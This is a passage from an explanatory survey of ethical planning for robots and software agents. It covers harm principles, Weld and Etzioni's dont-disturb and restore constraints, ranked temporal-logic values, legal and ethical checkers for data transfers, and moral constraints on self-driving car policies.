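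The difference comes from the unavoidable crash. In the first puzzle, the permissible plan ended with no harm, so there was nothing to check. In the second, every plan ended with a crashed train. To approve a plan, the program had to show that no shortened version would have prevented the crash, and a 22-step plan has 2²² = 4,194,304 versions. The program rejected bad plans quickly because it tried the empty version first, and the cat survives if the player does nothing. Programs that also ran the full check on unfinished plans failed to solve the second puzzle within an hour.

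Benninger also found that the result can depend on how the modeller writes the actions. The planner turned each move into a separate action with fixed positions, such as "move right from square 2 to square 3". If the program left out an earlier move, the player was no longer on square 2, so the program skipped this move and the next. It could therefore miss a shortened plan that would have avoided a harm, and approve a plan it should have rejected. Rewriting the action as "move right" solved this, but increased the translation time for one small problem from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

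The small problem also shows how strict the do-no-harm principle is. A crate is already on the track when the game begins, so a train will crash if the player does nothing. The player plans to push a different crate to the goal. If the player skipped the first move, the later moves would happen to push the first crate off the track. Because leaving out part of the plan would prevent the crash, the principle forbids the plan, even though it does no more damage than doing nothing.

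### Harm that is gone by the end

All six definitions assume that the modeller knows exactly what each action and event will do. The model cannot represent a plan that kills someone with a probability of 1%, because such a plan would need two possible final states. Later definitions of harm cover such cases. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures the harm of an action by how much better off people could expect to have been if the agent had taken a default action instead. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default utility as its standard of comparison. Neither definition is a principle for choosing plans, and both require someone to decide what the default is.

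The second limit is that under five of the six principles, harm counts only if it is present in the final state, while the deontological principle covers only the actions. Judging harm by the final state allows an early loss for a later gain, but it also means that a harm doesn't count if the agent undoes it before the plan ends. A robot could lock someone in a room, finish its work undisturbed and then unlock the door. If the modeller rated locking the door as neutral, the plan would be permissible under the do-no-harm principle.

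This changes the verdict on the smart home. Turning on the lights and then evacuating still violates double effect, because having the lights on is a bad fact and a means to safety. But if the house turns the lights off once everyone is out, the final state contains no bad fact and the plan becomes permissible. Unfortunately, double effect would also permit the care robot to lie to Mr Smith to make him exercise if it admitted the truth afterwards, because his false belief would be gone and his health would remain. The lie would be permitted unless the modeller had given the act of lying itself a negative utility.

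Lindner and colleagues suggest that the modeller can add a fact that becomes true when a harm occurs and stays true. For Mr Smith, this could be "someone has deceived him", with a utility of −1. The do-no-harm principle would then forbid the plan, but the new fact isn't enough for double effect. If the program deletes only that fact, Mr Smith still believes the lie and still exercises, so the record of the deception is a side effect. The modeller would also have to make the exercise depend on the record, or use values that refer to the whole course of a plan.

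Benninger suggests forbidding any temporary harm that the agent could have avoided. This would speed up the search, because the planner could discard a plan as soon as it caused such a harm. But it would also bring back part of the original problem, since a robot could never cause a small, necessary harm and repair it later.

### A planner that cleans up after itself

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) had already built both options into a planner to stop agents from causing damage while following orders. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to free up disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files.

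They propose two kinds of constraint. A condition $C$ can refer to any object, such as "$f$ is compressed" for any file $f$, and $C\theta$ is the condition for one particular object. $W_0$ describes the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after step $j$. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb*$(C)$ if, for every object and every step $j$,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta.$$

In other words, if the condition held at the start, it must hold after every step. The weaker constraint *restore*$(C)$ requires it to hold only at the end of the plan, and makes an exception if the user's goal $G$ requires it to be false:

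$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(W_n \models C\theta \;\text{ or }\; G \models \neg C\theta\bigr).$$

The agent refuses an order that it can't carry out without violating a dont-disturb constraint, but it puts orders ahead of restore constraints. For example, it must never delete a file that has no backup, but it may uncompress a file to print it, as long as it compresses the file again if it can.

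Weld and Etzioni apply dont-disturb constraints while the planner is building the plan. Suppose a constraint requires every file to either exist or have a copy on tape. Deleting *paper.tex* would violate this constraint unless the file is on tape, so the planner can either add a step to back it up first or leave out the deletion. If an action causes damage only under certain conditions, the planner can also prevent those conditions.

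Each check takes time proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. It takes much less computation than the do-no-harm check because it compares each state only with the starting state, not with millions of shortened plans. The restore constraints are less reliable because the planner first finds a way to achieve the goal and then adds steps to undo the side effects. If it chose an action whose side effects are permanent, it doesn't go back to look for a better one. Weld and Etzioni found that this caused no problems in the cases they examined, since most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

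The two approaches also disagree about which plans cause harm.

| What happens to the harm | Do-no-harm | Dont-disturb | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent causes it, then repairs it | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| It exists at the start; the agent removes it, then brings it back | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| The agent causes it, and it remains | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible unless the goal requires it |

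Weld and Etzioni assume that nothing changes except through the agent's actions, so they can't represent a runaway trolley. They discuss harm through inaction only as an open problem. An agent could try to stop other people from violating the constraints, but Weld and Etzioni expect users to find this very annoying. The agent might also neglect useful work because it is constantly looking for dangers to prevent. Lindner and colleagues model outside events, so their Asimovian principle gives a definite answer about inaction, but under that principle every option in the trolley cases is wrong.

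### Explaining the verdict to people

A user who is told that a plan is impermissible may want to know what is wrong with it. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, built a system that gives the reasons. It writes the principle as a logical formula and looks for the smallest sets of facts that make the formula true or false. If the second and third actions in a three-action plan are bad, either one is enough to make the plan impermissible under the deontological principle. The system can also report that the user has to avoid both actions to make the plan permissible.

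Users can also ask *contrastive* questions, such as "why A rather than B?" In the example, a railway conductor uses a planner that follows a do-no-harm principle and recommends leaving the lever alone. The conductor asks why it doesn't recommend pulling the lever. The system looks for a plan that pulls the lever and satisfies the principle. When it finds none, it drops the principle, creates a plan that pulls the lever, and compares this plan with the original. It explains that the original plan is permissible because the man's action doesn't cause the five deaths, while the new plan is impermissible because his action causes the one death. The conductor can then ask the same question under utilitarianism and get a different answer.

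The system can also generate a permissible plan directly. For the deontological principle, it removes every bad action before planning. For the do-no-harm principle, it adds facts that record which harms the agent's actions have produced and requires the plan to end without any such harm.

This version uses a simpler test for causing harm. A plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and one of the plan's actions has it as an effect. This is quick to check. But because the model has no outside events, the modeller has to write the one person's death as a direct effect of pulling the lever. Sarmiento and colleagues criticise this kind of model because it treats pulling a lever much like shooting someone. In the original model, where the trolley does the killing, pulling the lever would cause no harm under the simpler test.

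Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online to test the explanations and analysed the answers of the 245 who took between 3 and 30 minutes. Each participant read the lever case and a robot's verdict on it, with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or the do-no-harm principle. Half of the six versions were contrastive and also explained the verdict on doing nothing. Participants then read the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, or that neither is.

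Participants who had read a deontological or do-no-harm explanation thought the robot was less likely to approve of pushing than those who had read a utilitarian one did. The comparison between deontology and utilitarianism is more informative because both had permitted pulling the lever, so participants must have used the reasons to tell the two robots apart. Contrastive explanations had somewhat larger effects than the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the comparison for themselves.

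Some of the predictions were mistaken. Refraining is permissible under the do-no-harm principle, yet participants who had read an explanation based on it rated "neither is ethical" as more likely than the utilitarian group did, as did those who had read the contrastive deontological explanation. The study tested only simple principles, on dilemmas that a single action resolves. Krarup and colleagues expect that a principle with several conditions, such as double effect, may itself need to be explained before people can understand verdicts based on it.

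## A planner that searches for the plan with the best values

The six principles in the trolley example sort finished plans into permissible and impermissible ones, but they don't rank the permissible ones. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi and colleagues give the planner a ranked list of values and have it search for a best plan, meaning one that no other plan beats on that list. They define the ranking and work out how hard the search is, but leave building a working planner to future research.

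### Values that cover the whole course of a plan

They write values in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about how a situation changes over time. Researchers widely use it to state goals and safety constraints for agents, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes. A plan and a starting state together produce a *history*, the sequence of states the agent passes through, and a formula is true or false of the whole history. Three formulas for a robot that delivers blood in a hospital show the main operators:

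- **Always:** $G\,\neg\text{dangerous}$ means that the robot never does anything dangerous.
- **Eventually:** $F\,\text{destination}$ means that the robot reaches its destination at some point.
- **Until:** $\neg\text{horn}\;U\;\text{asked}$ means that the robot doesn't sound its horn until it has asked people to move.

$G$ and $F$ are the same operators as □ and ◇ in the smart home's fire property. "Until" also requires its second part to become true eventually, so a robot that never asks violates the third value even if it never uses the horn.

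A fourth operator, $X$, refers to the next state. Grandi and colleagues give the example of closing external doors immediately after opening them in cold weather, which a designer could write as

$$G\,\bigl((\text{cold} \wedge \text{door open}) \rightarrow X\,\neg\,\text{door open}\bigr).$$

Whether the robot may open the door now depends on what it does next.

In this logic, the value $G\,\neg\text{locked in}$ rules out the earlier plan to lock someone in a room and unlock the door afterwards, but $F\,G\,\neg\text{locked in}$ permits it, because in a finite history "eventually always" requires only that the condition hold at the end. The designer can therefore decide, for each value, whether repairing a harm is good enough. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb and restore constraints make a similar distinction.

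The paper's printed definition of "always" is missing a negation. It reads $G\varphi = \neg(\top\,U\,\varphi)$, where $\top$ is a statement true in every state, which means that $\varphi$ never holds. The paper's examples follow the standard definition, $\neg(\top\,U\,\neg\varphi)$.

### How ranked values compare two plans

Grandi and colleagues call a situation a *moral conflict* if no plan satisfies all the agent's values. One response is to give up as few values as possible. But suppose the only values are "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and no plan satisfies both. Either option gives up one value, so the two are equally good by this standard.

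They therefore sort the values into levels, $\Omega_1$ to $\Omega_m$, and use each level only to break ties at the levels above it. If $Sat_k(\pi)$ is the set of values at level $k$ that plan $\pi$ satisfies, then $\pi_2$ is better than $\pi_1$ when, for some level $k$,

$$Sat_k(\pi_1) \subset Sat_k(\pi_2) \quad \text{and} \quad Sat_j(\pi_1) = Sat_j(\pi_2) \text{ for every } j < k.$$

At the first level where the plans differ, the better plan must satisfy every value the other satisfies and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other breaks, the two are incomparable. A second version of the ranking compares the number of values satisfied at each level, so it can compare any two plans. This version works like the plan order in Ethan, the aircraft program, except that the values can be temporal.

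The agent's own goals, called desires, form one more level. A number $\mu$, the agent's *degree of morality*, sets its position. With $\mu = 1$ the goals come before every value, and a higher $\mu$ moves them down the levels.

### The blood-delivery robot

In the worked example, people are blocking a robot's way. The robot can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which clears the way without delay but annoys them. Near an operating theatre, the horn is also dangerous. The robot starts far from the theatre and compares two plans.

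| Value or goal | Ask, then move | Sound horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Value 1: never do anything dangerous | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Value 2: never annoy anyone | Satisfied | Broken |
| Goal: reach the destination | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Goal: reach it without delay | Broken | Satisfied |

With $\mu = 3$, the goals come last. The plans tie on danger, and only the plan to ask satisfies the value about annoyance, so the robot asks. To represent an urgent delivery to an ongoing surgery, Grandi and colleagues lower $\mu$ to 2, which puts the goals above the value about annoyance. The plans still tie on danger, but the horn plan satisfies both goals and the other plan satisfies only one, so the robot sounds the horn.

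Near the theatre, sounding the horn violates the top value, so the robot asks instead, however urgent the delivery is. With $\mu = 1$ it would sound the horn even there, which is why Grandi and colleagues restrict $\mu$ to 2 or 3 for this robot.

The delivery is urgent because a patient needs the blood, so it is odd to represent urgency as a lower degree of morality. A designer could get the same choice by adding "the patient receives blood in time" as a value ranked above annoyance.

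The example also makes little use of temporal logic. No action in the model makes "annoyed" or "dangerous" false again, so the final state shows whether either was ever true. These facts are permanent records, like the ones Lindner and colleagues suggested for temporary harms. Temporal logic is more useful for rules like the one about doors, because the designer can state the order of events directly without adding a fact to record it.

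The ranking makes choices easy to explain because the choice between two comparable plans always depends on a single level. For example, the robot asked because the horn would have annoyed people and was no safer.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time. The program simulates each plan and checks every value against the resulting history.

Deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, like the utilitarian check on a finished plan. So is detecting a moral conflict, because the program has to establish that no plan satisfies every value. Ordinary planning, where the only value is to reach a goal, is also PSPACE-complete, so adding temporal values and rankings doesn't move planning into a harder complexity class. But on a large problem a robot may be unable to confirm that it has found the best plan, and Grandi and colleagues suggest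 looking for methods that guarantee a good approximation.

### When other agents may interfere

All of this assumes that nothing changes unless the robot acts. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) adds other agents, who share the same ranked values. It also lets values refer to both actions and states, so a value can forbid an act regardless of its result.

One example is a childcare robot with toys to share between Adam and Beth. The values, from highest to lowest, are that each child ends up with a toy, that nobody ever takes a toy from someone else, and that the children end up with equal numbers. With two toys, the robot can satisfy all three values by giving one to each child. With one toy, its best plan is to give the toy to either child, which breaks the equality value. If equality were the top value, the robot would keep the toy.

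These results assume that a central planner controls every agent. An agent that plans alone doesn't know what the others will do, so each of its plans could lead to many histories. An *optimistic* agent compares plans by their best possible history, and a *pessimistic* agent by their worst.

The optimistic and pessimistic criteria can both fail to distinguish plans that differ morally. If several agents want a bin emptied, an optimistic agent has no reason to empty it, because someone else might, so the best outcome is the same either way. In the toy example, a pessimistic robot has no reason to avoid taking toys, because whatever it does, the worst case is that Adam blocks all its moves while Beth breaks as many values as she can.

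Grandi, Lorini and Parker therefore define two kinds of blame that an agent can anticipate before acting:

- **Passive blame:** the others might act in such a way that the value fails, although a different plan by this agent would have saved it.
- **Active blame:** this agent's plan makes the value fail whatever the others do, although the value could have held if this agent had chosen differently.

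An agent that leaves the bin alone risks passive blame. A robot incurs both kinds of blame if it takes a toy and neither if it doesn't, even if somebody else takes one.

| Criterion | Take a toy? | Empty the bin? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | No | No preference |
| Pessimistic | No preference | Yes |
| Avoid blame | No | Yes |

The bin is an easy case for the pessimist because emptying it guarantees the result. Avoiding blame is the only criterion that settles both cases, but it isn't yet a complete method for ranking plans. Grandi and colleagues define blame for one value at a time and give no rule for comparing plans that each incur some blame. For example, if there is only one toy, the robot is open to passive blame whichever child it chooses, because it could have given the toy to the other.

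*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) proves that agents can coordinate using a related idea, anticipated responsibility. If every agent chooses a plan that carries no such responsibility for an avoidable outcome, that outcome doesn't occur.

Plans are also harder to compare when the planner is uncertain what other agents will do. Comparing two plans optimistically or pessimistically is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a plan carries blame for a single value, because the program may have to consider everything the other agents could do.

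### Turning ethical rules into soft goals

A designer can also translate the ethics into a form that existing planners accept. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny et al., 2021) introduces *ethical rules*, which express preferences among the ethically relevant features of a plan and can represent several moral theories. The paper shows how to compile these rules into *soft goals* in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. A planner must achieve its ordinary goals but can leave a soft goal unmet and incur a penalty.

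For the blood robot, reaching the destination could be an ordinary goal and "nobody is annoyed" a soft one. The planner would then look for a route that avoids annoying people and use the horn if every alternative were worse. In an earlier paper, *Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (2020), Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru studied a similar choice, in which a self-driving car has to take its passengers to hospital by either a fast toll highway or a slow side road.

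Compared with the approach of Grandi and colleagues, the main advantage is practical, since planners that handle soft goals already exist.

### A planner that consults legal and ethical checkers

Laws and ethical guidelines can be too complicated, and differ too much between countries, for a planner's designers to encode them all. In *Towards Legally and Ethically Correct Online HTN Planning for Data Transfer* (2022), Hayashi and Satoh therefore design a planner that calls two separate programs, a legal checker and an ethical checker, when it moves personal data between servers. The planner treats a legal norm as a precondition that an action must meet, and an ethical norm as an increase in the action's cost.

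In their example, the planner has to fetch data about people's habits from server 2, have server 4 analyse it for marketing, and deliver the result to server 5. The lowest-cost route goes through server 1 before the analysis and server 7 after it. Once the planner has fetched the data, the legal checker reports that the data is not allowed to enter the country where server 1 is. The precondition for the next transfer therefore fails, so the planner sends the data through server 3 instead.

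After the analysis, the ethical checker flags sending the result to server 7, which belongs to another company. The planner raises the cost of that transfer from 1 to 10, which brings the route through server 7 from 2 to 11. The planner then switches to the route through server 3, which costs 3. Hayashi and Satoh's planner revises the whole remaining plan, whereas the deontic agent in the rescue simulation by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues replaces only its next action and keeps the rest of its task list.

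They write that the agent would use the unethical route only if it had no other option. But with these costs, it would also use that route if every alternative cost more than 11. Nashed and colleagues criticised this trade-off in reward functions.

Hayashi and Satoh had not yet connected any checkers, so they supplied both verdicts by hand. Planning and replanning took between 0.003 and 0.006 seconds on average. In their design, the checkers examine only the next action, just before the agent carries it out. The checks therefore use the latest information, but on a different network the data might reach a server from which every onward transfer is illegal before the checkers find the problem.

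In *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (2025), Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues connect the checkers and also run them before the first action. The planner generates its lowest-cost plan, and the legal checker tests whether each action complies with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A single illegal action rules out the plan. The planner then generates the next lowest-cost plan, and continues until it has a set number of legal plans or no plans remain.

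The ethical checker compares these whole plans on six criteria, from most to least important: technical safety, data sensitivity, bias, efficiency, regulatory safety and data parsimony (using as little data as possible). Some scores add up over the plan. For example, the data sensitivity score counts the sensitive categories that the plan moves and processes, so whether one more transfer is acceptable can depend on the others. The legal check judges each action separately, so a duty to delete data after processing it would need either a record in the state or a temporal rule like the one about doors.

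The planner can call both checkers again during execution. In one test scenario, server 4 has just processed the data and server 7 is due to pass on the result when server 7's safety level drops. The ethical checker then selects a route through a safer server. In another, the planner has already loaded an item of data when a user withdraws permission to take it out of the EU, so the planner switches to a different set of data.

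Hayashi and colleagues measured efficiency in eight scenarios. In the basic design, the checkers query the planner whenever they need a fact and recheck the plans after every action. In a faster design, each checker keeps its own copy of the facts that affect its norms, and the planner skips the recheck after a successful action that changes none of those facts. This reduced the number of messages in the simplest scenario from 16,916 to 25. Average computing time fell to 48% of the original, although the slowest scenario still took about 50 seconds. Everything ran on one laptop, so these times exclude network delays. The researchers didn't test whether people would agree with the chosen plans.

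The planner generated at most 16 plans in each test, in order of cost, so higher-cost plans that might have been better never reached the ethical checker. Ethical checks were applied only after the search and did not guide it. Hayashi and colleagues propose generating more varied plans or consulting the checkers during the search. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) divides the legal checker's work among specialised agents that interpret the statute, evaluate the business context and assess risk.

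### One serious value against many minor ones

A strict ranking lets one small breach of a high value outweigh any number of breaches of lower ones. Among the six criteria for data transfers, efficiency ranks above regulatory safety. If two legal plans tie on the first three criteria, the planner chooses the one that avoids a busy server, even if the other gives people's data much stronger protection. The blood robot would accept any delay, even one that killed the patient, to avoid a horn blast that was only slightly dangerous.

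Grandi and colleagues reply that they chose a strict ranking over numerical weights because of this property, which guarantees that many lesser values, such as politeness, can never override safety. With weights of 10 for safety and 1 for each of twelve politeness rules, a planner would choose an unsafe plan over one that broke all twelve.

That is a good reason to use a ranking when no amount of rudeness could justify the danger. Weights would give the same guarantee in this case if safety had a weight of 13. The designer still has to decide whether lesser values should ever together outweigh a greater one.

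The designer can put values on the same level, and the second version of the ranking by Grandi and colleagues counts those values equally. The ethical checker used by Hayashi and colleagues can combine criteria of equal rank using Copeland's voting method, which compares the plans in pairs and scores each by its wins and losses. Hayashi and colleagues gave each of the six criteria a different rank in their tests, so they didn't try this method.

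Neither reply accounts for the size of a breach. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees. Repeated breaches are a similar problem. Once the robot has annoyed one person, it has broken "never annoy anyone" for the whole plan, so nine more blasts of the horn don't count against it. Li et al. (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, instead score each history by how badly it fails a set of prioritised preferences, and look for a policy with the lowest expected score.

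A designer who keeps the strict ranking can split a value into several. "Never cause serious danger" could rank above getting the blood to the patient in time, and "never cause slight danger" below it. The robot would then sound the horn when the danger was slight and the patient couldn't wait. But someone has to decide where slight danger ends, and just past that point the robot would again let the patient die to avoid the risk.

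## A self-driving car whose policy must satisfy a moral principle

The blood-delivery robot can follow a fixed plan because its actions always have their stated effects. A self-driving car doesn't know how many pedestrians are on a road until it turns onto it, so it needs a policy that covers both busy and quiet roads. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, apply the moral test to the policy as a whole. Their *ethically compliant autonomous system* has three parts:

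- The **decision-making model** describes the task, here as an MDP. For the car, it contains the map, the speeds and the travel times, but no ethics.
- The **ethical context** holds the information needed for a moral judgement, such as a list of states the car must never enter.
- The **moral principle** $\rho$ is a function that takes a policy and returns "moral" or "immoral".

The system then looks for the policy with the highest task value among the moral ones:

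$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi).$$

The reward function does not include ethics, so no amount of saved time can make up for failing the moral test, which takes place before the car sets off.

### From a moral principle to a linear program

With 100 states and four actions in each, there are about $10^{60}$ policies, far too many to test one by one. Svegliato and colleagues instead turn the search into a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard methods solve such problems efficiently.

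The unknowns are *occupancy measures*. For each state $s$ and action $a$, $\mu_{sa}$ is the expected number of times the agent takes $a$ in $s$, with later occasions discounted by $\gamma$. If $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu}\;& \sum_{s,a} \mu_{sa}\,R(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\;& \sum_{a'} \mu_{s'a'} = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,\mu_{sa} \;\text{ for every } s', \\
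& \mu_{sa} \geq 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the equation, the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Once the program has found the best counts, the probability of taking $a$ in $s$ is $\mu_{sa}$ divided by the total count for $s$.

The moral principle becomes one or more extra constraints on $\mu$. If these are linear too, the problem remains a linear program. Otherwise it needs slower nonlinear methods.

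### Three moral theories as constraints

Svegliato and colleagues give formal versions of three moral theories, each of which needs different information in advance.

*Divine command theory* holds that an act is right or wrong because a god commands or forbids it. In the formal version, the developer supplies a set $F$ of forbidden states. A policy is moral if none of its actions has any chance of leading into one:

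$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu_{sa} = 0 \quad \text{for every } s, a \text{ and } f \in F.$$

For *prima facie duties*, the developer supplies a list of duties, a penalty $\phi(\delta, s')$ for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s'$, and a tolerance $\tau$. A policy is moral if its expected total penalty stays within the tolerance:

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu_{sa} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \phi(\delta, s') \leq \tau,$$

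where $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties neglected in $s'$. The paper defines this total without discounting, but the $\mu$ in the constraint is discounted. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a breach ten steps into a trip would count for only about a third of its penalty.

For *virtue ethics*, the developer supplies *moral trajectories*, which record the states a moral exemplar passed through and the actions the exemplar took. A policy is moral if, in every state, it takes an action that some exemplar took in the same state. The constraint therefore sets $\mu_{sa}$ to 0 for every action $a$ that no exemplar took in state $s$.

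Svegliato and colleagues criticise ethical governors, including Winfield's robots, as myopic, whereas their own method can avoid dead ends. Suppose a slip road leads only to a highway where every available speed is forbidden. A filter that checks one move at a time would let the car onto the slip road. In the linear program, every action at the end of the slip road has a count of 0, so the consistency equation makes the count for arriving there 0 too.

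Apart from dead ends, the first and third frameworks judge each action on its own, so whether the car may speed on one road doesn't depend on what it does on the next. Only the duties framework links the steps, because their penalties all count toward one tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1, and speeding on a stretch of road saves ten seconds but carries a penalty of 2. If this is the only possible breach, the best moral policy is to speed on half of all trips, chosen at random.

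### The price of morality

A moral policy may do worse at the task. Svegliato and colleagues define the *price of morality* as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best moral policy and that of the best policy without the moral constraint:

$$\psi = \max_{s}\,\bigl|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s)\bigr|.$$

If no policy passes the test, the system is *unrealizable*. This happens under virtue ethics, for example, if no exemplar ever acted in the state where the car starts. The program then has no solution, whereas Ethan, the aircraft program, falls back on the least bad option. Svegliato and colleagues say the developer should reconsider the system's moral implications, and could then extend the model or adjust the ethical context if that is safe.

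### Driving across a simulated city

The frameworks were tested on three trips through a simulated city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road, the car finds light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then drives 10 miles per hour below the limit (low speed), at the limit (normal) or 10 above it (high). The reward depends on travel time.

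For divine command theory, the forbidden states are those where the car drives at high speed and, in one version, also those where it drives at normal speed in heavy traffic. The duties are *careful operation*, which the car neglects in those same states, and *smooth operation*, which it neglects by driving slowly in light traffic. Neglecting careful operation carries the higher penalty. The cautious exemplars drive at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. Other exemplars avoid highways, the school and the college.

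The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy.

| Framework | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divine command | No high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | Also no normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
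| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | Both kinds of exemplar | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Without a moral principle, the car takes the shortest route at high speed. On one trip from home to the office, that route includes Sunrise Highway. Under divine command theory, the car keeps to the same route but slows down. Under the duties framework with a tolerance of 9, it also keeps to this route but uses the tolerance on the first road, where it sometimes drives at high speed in light traffic and drives at normal speed in heavy traffic. With either kind of exemplar, it takes a longer route past the pizza place and the town hall.

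The last row doesn't fit the printed definition of virtue ethics. Under that definition, an action is acceptable if any exemplar took it, so adding exemplars can only give the car more options, and the price should fall or stay the same. Instead, the price rose on all three trips, which suggests that the simulation required the car both to be cautious and to avoid the listed places.

### Seven experts try both methods

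Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether their method helps developers. They recruited seven planning and robotics experts who had worked with MDPs but had no experience in ethics. Each expert programmed the same moral requirements twice, once by changing the reward function and once by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance. The order was random.

The car was allowed to drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It was never allowed to drive at high speed in heavy traffic.

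All the policies produced with the duties framework met the requirements and were the fastest that did so, with exactly one violation on average. Most of the policies produced by changing rewards failed. Some were faster but broke the rules too often, and others were slower than necessary. Development took an average of 24 minutes with the duties framework and 45 minutes with rewards.

The study had only seven participants, and its requirements suited the duties framework because "at most once on average" translates directly into a tolerance. A reward function has no such setting, so a developer has to try different penalties and see how often the car speeds. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a limit on average behaviour is easier to write as a constraint than as a reward. The experts were given their moral requirements, so the study didn't test whether the framework helps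 anyone choose them.

### Is a list of forbidden states divine command theory?

The formal version of divine command theory is a list of forbidden states, in the same form as an engineer's list of unsafe states. It does not represent a god, positive commands or reasons for the prohibitions. In the sample code for the researchers' software library, published on npm as *morality*, a programmer creates a "DivineCommandTheory" by listing three numbers, 0, 4 and 10, which are positions on a grid.

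The driving results strengthen this objection. On each of the three trips, divine command theory with the longer list and virtue ethics with cautious exemplars led to the same loss of value, although philosophers regard the two theories as very different. The losses matched because the developer had entered nearly the same driving rules in both. The list allows driving slowly in light traffic, which the exemplars never do, but a car trying to save time wouldn't do that anyway.

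A list can also have gaps that no religious or moral outlook would explain. Svegliato and colleagues keep "inconsiderate" states, meaning normal speed in heavy traffic, separate from "hazardous" states, meaning high speed anywhere. Used alone, the inconsiderate list would forbid passing a crowd at the speed limit but allow speeding past one. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2023), in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques*, repeated the city experiment with only the inconsiderate list and reported a 0% loss of time on every trip. They write that the list also covers high speed, but if it did, the car would have had to slow down for crowds and lose time.

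The duties framework also departs from Ross's theory. In the simulation, the car neglects the duty of careful operation because doing so saves time and some tolerance for neglecting duties is left, not because another duty outweighs it.

Svegliato and colleagues anticipate this objection, acknowledging that their frameworks are simplified and may miss nuances of the theories, and warning that a system is only as good as its model and ethical context. The formal version does keep one feature of an absolute command, since no reward can justify entering a forbidden state. These points defend the method, but the name still suggests that the moral content comes from the theory, when it comes from the developer. If the list were labelled "forbidden states" instead, the method would work identically and users would know to ask who wrote the list.

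### Averages and rare disasters

The duties framework limits the expected penalty, so it can treat frequent small breaches and a rare disaster as equivalent. Suppose the tolerance is 1. One policy incurs a penalty of 1 on every trip. Another incurs nothing on 999 trips out of 1,000 and a penalty of 1,000 on the remaining trip, when it hits a pedestrian. Both average 1 per trip, so both count as moral under the framework.

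The same problem arises in safe reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error under safety limits. Researchers often use a *constrained MDP*, which maximises reward while keeping an expected cost below a threshold, much as the duties framework does. *SteinGate* (2026) argues that a policy can meet such a limit despite rare catastrophic failures if enough other runs are safe. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) notes that an average doesn't determine how costs are distributed across runs.

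A developer could raise the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, which would proportionally lower the acceptable probability of a collision. This is a reasonable reply if the penalty reflects how bad the harm is, but it relies on the assumption that enough safe trips can always offset a death.

Svegliato and colleagues suggest that developers can also combine frameworks by requiring a policy to satisfy several moral principles at once. Hitting a pedestrian could then be a forbidden state, while minor breaches share a tolerance. But a forbidden state must have a probability of exactly 0. In a realistic model, every trip carries some risk of hitting a pedestrian, so the policy could not allow any trips.

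Other constraints fall between these two. A reason-based agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) may follow any course of action that is sufficiently unlikely to violate a moral constraint. Another constraint limits the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average penalty over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In the worst 1% of trips, the first policy above has an average penalty of 1. The second has an average of 100, because one in ten of those trips has a penalty of 1,000. A CVaR limit of 10 would rule out the second policy. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a CVaR limit to train robots to avoid obstacles.

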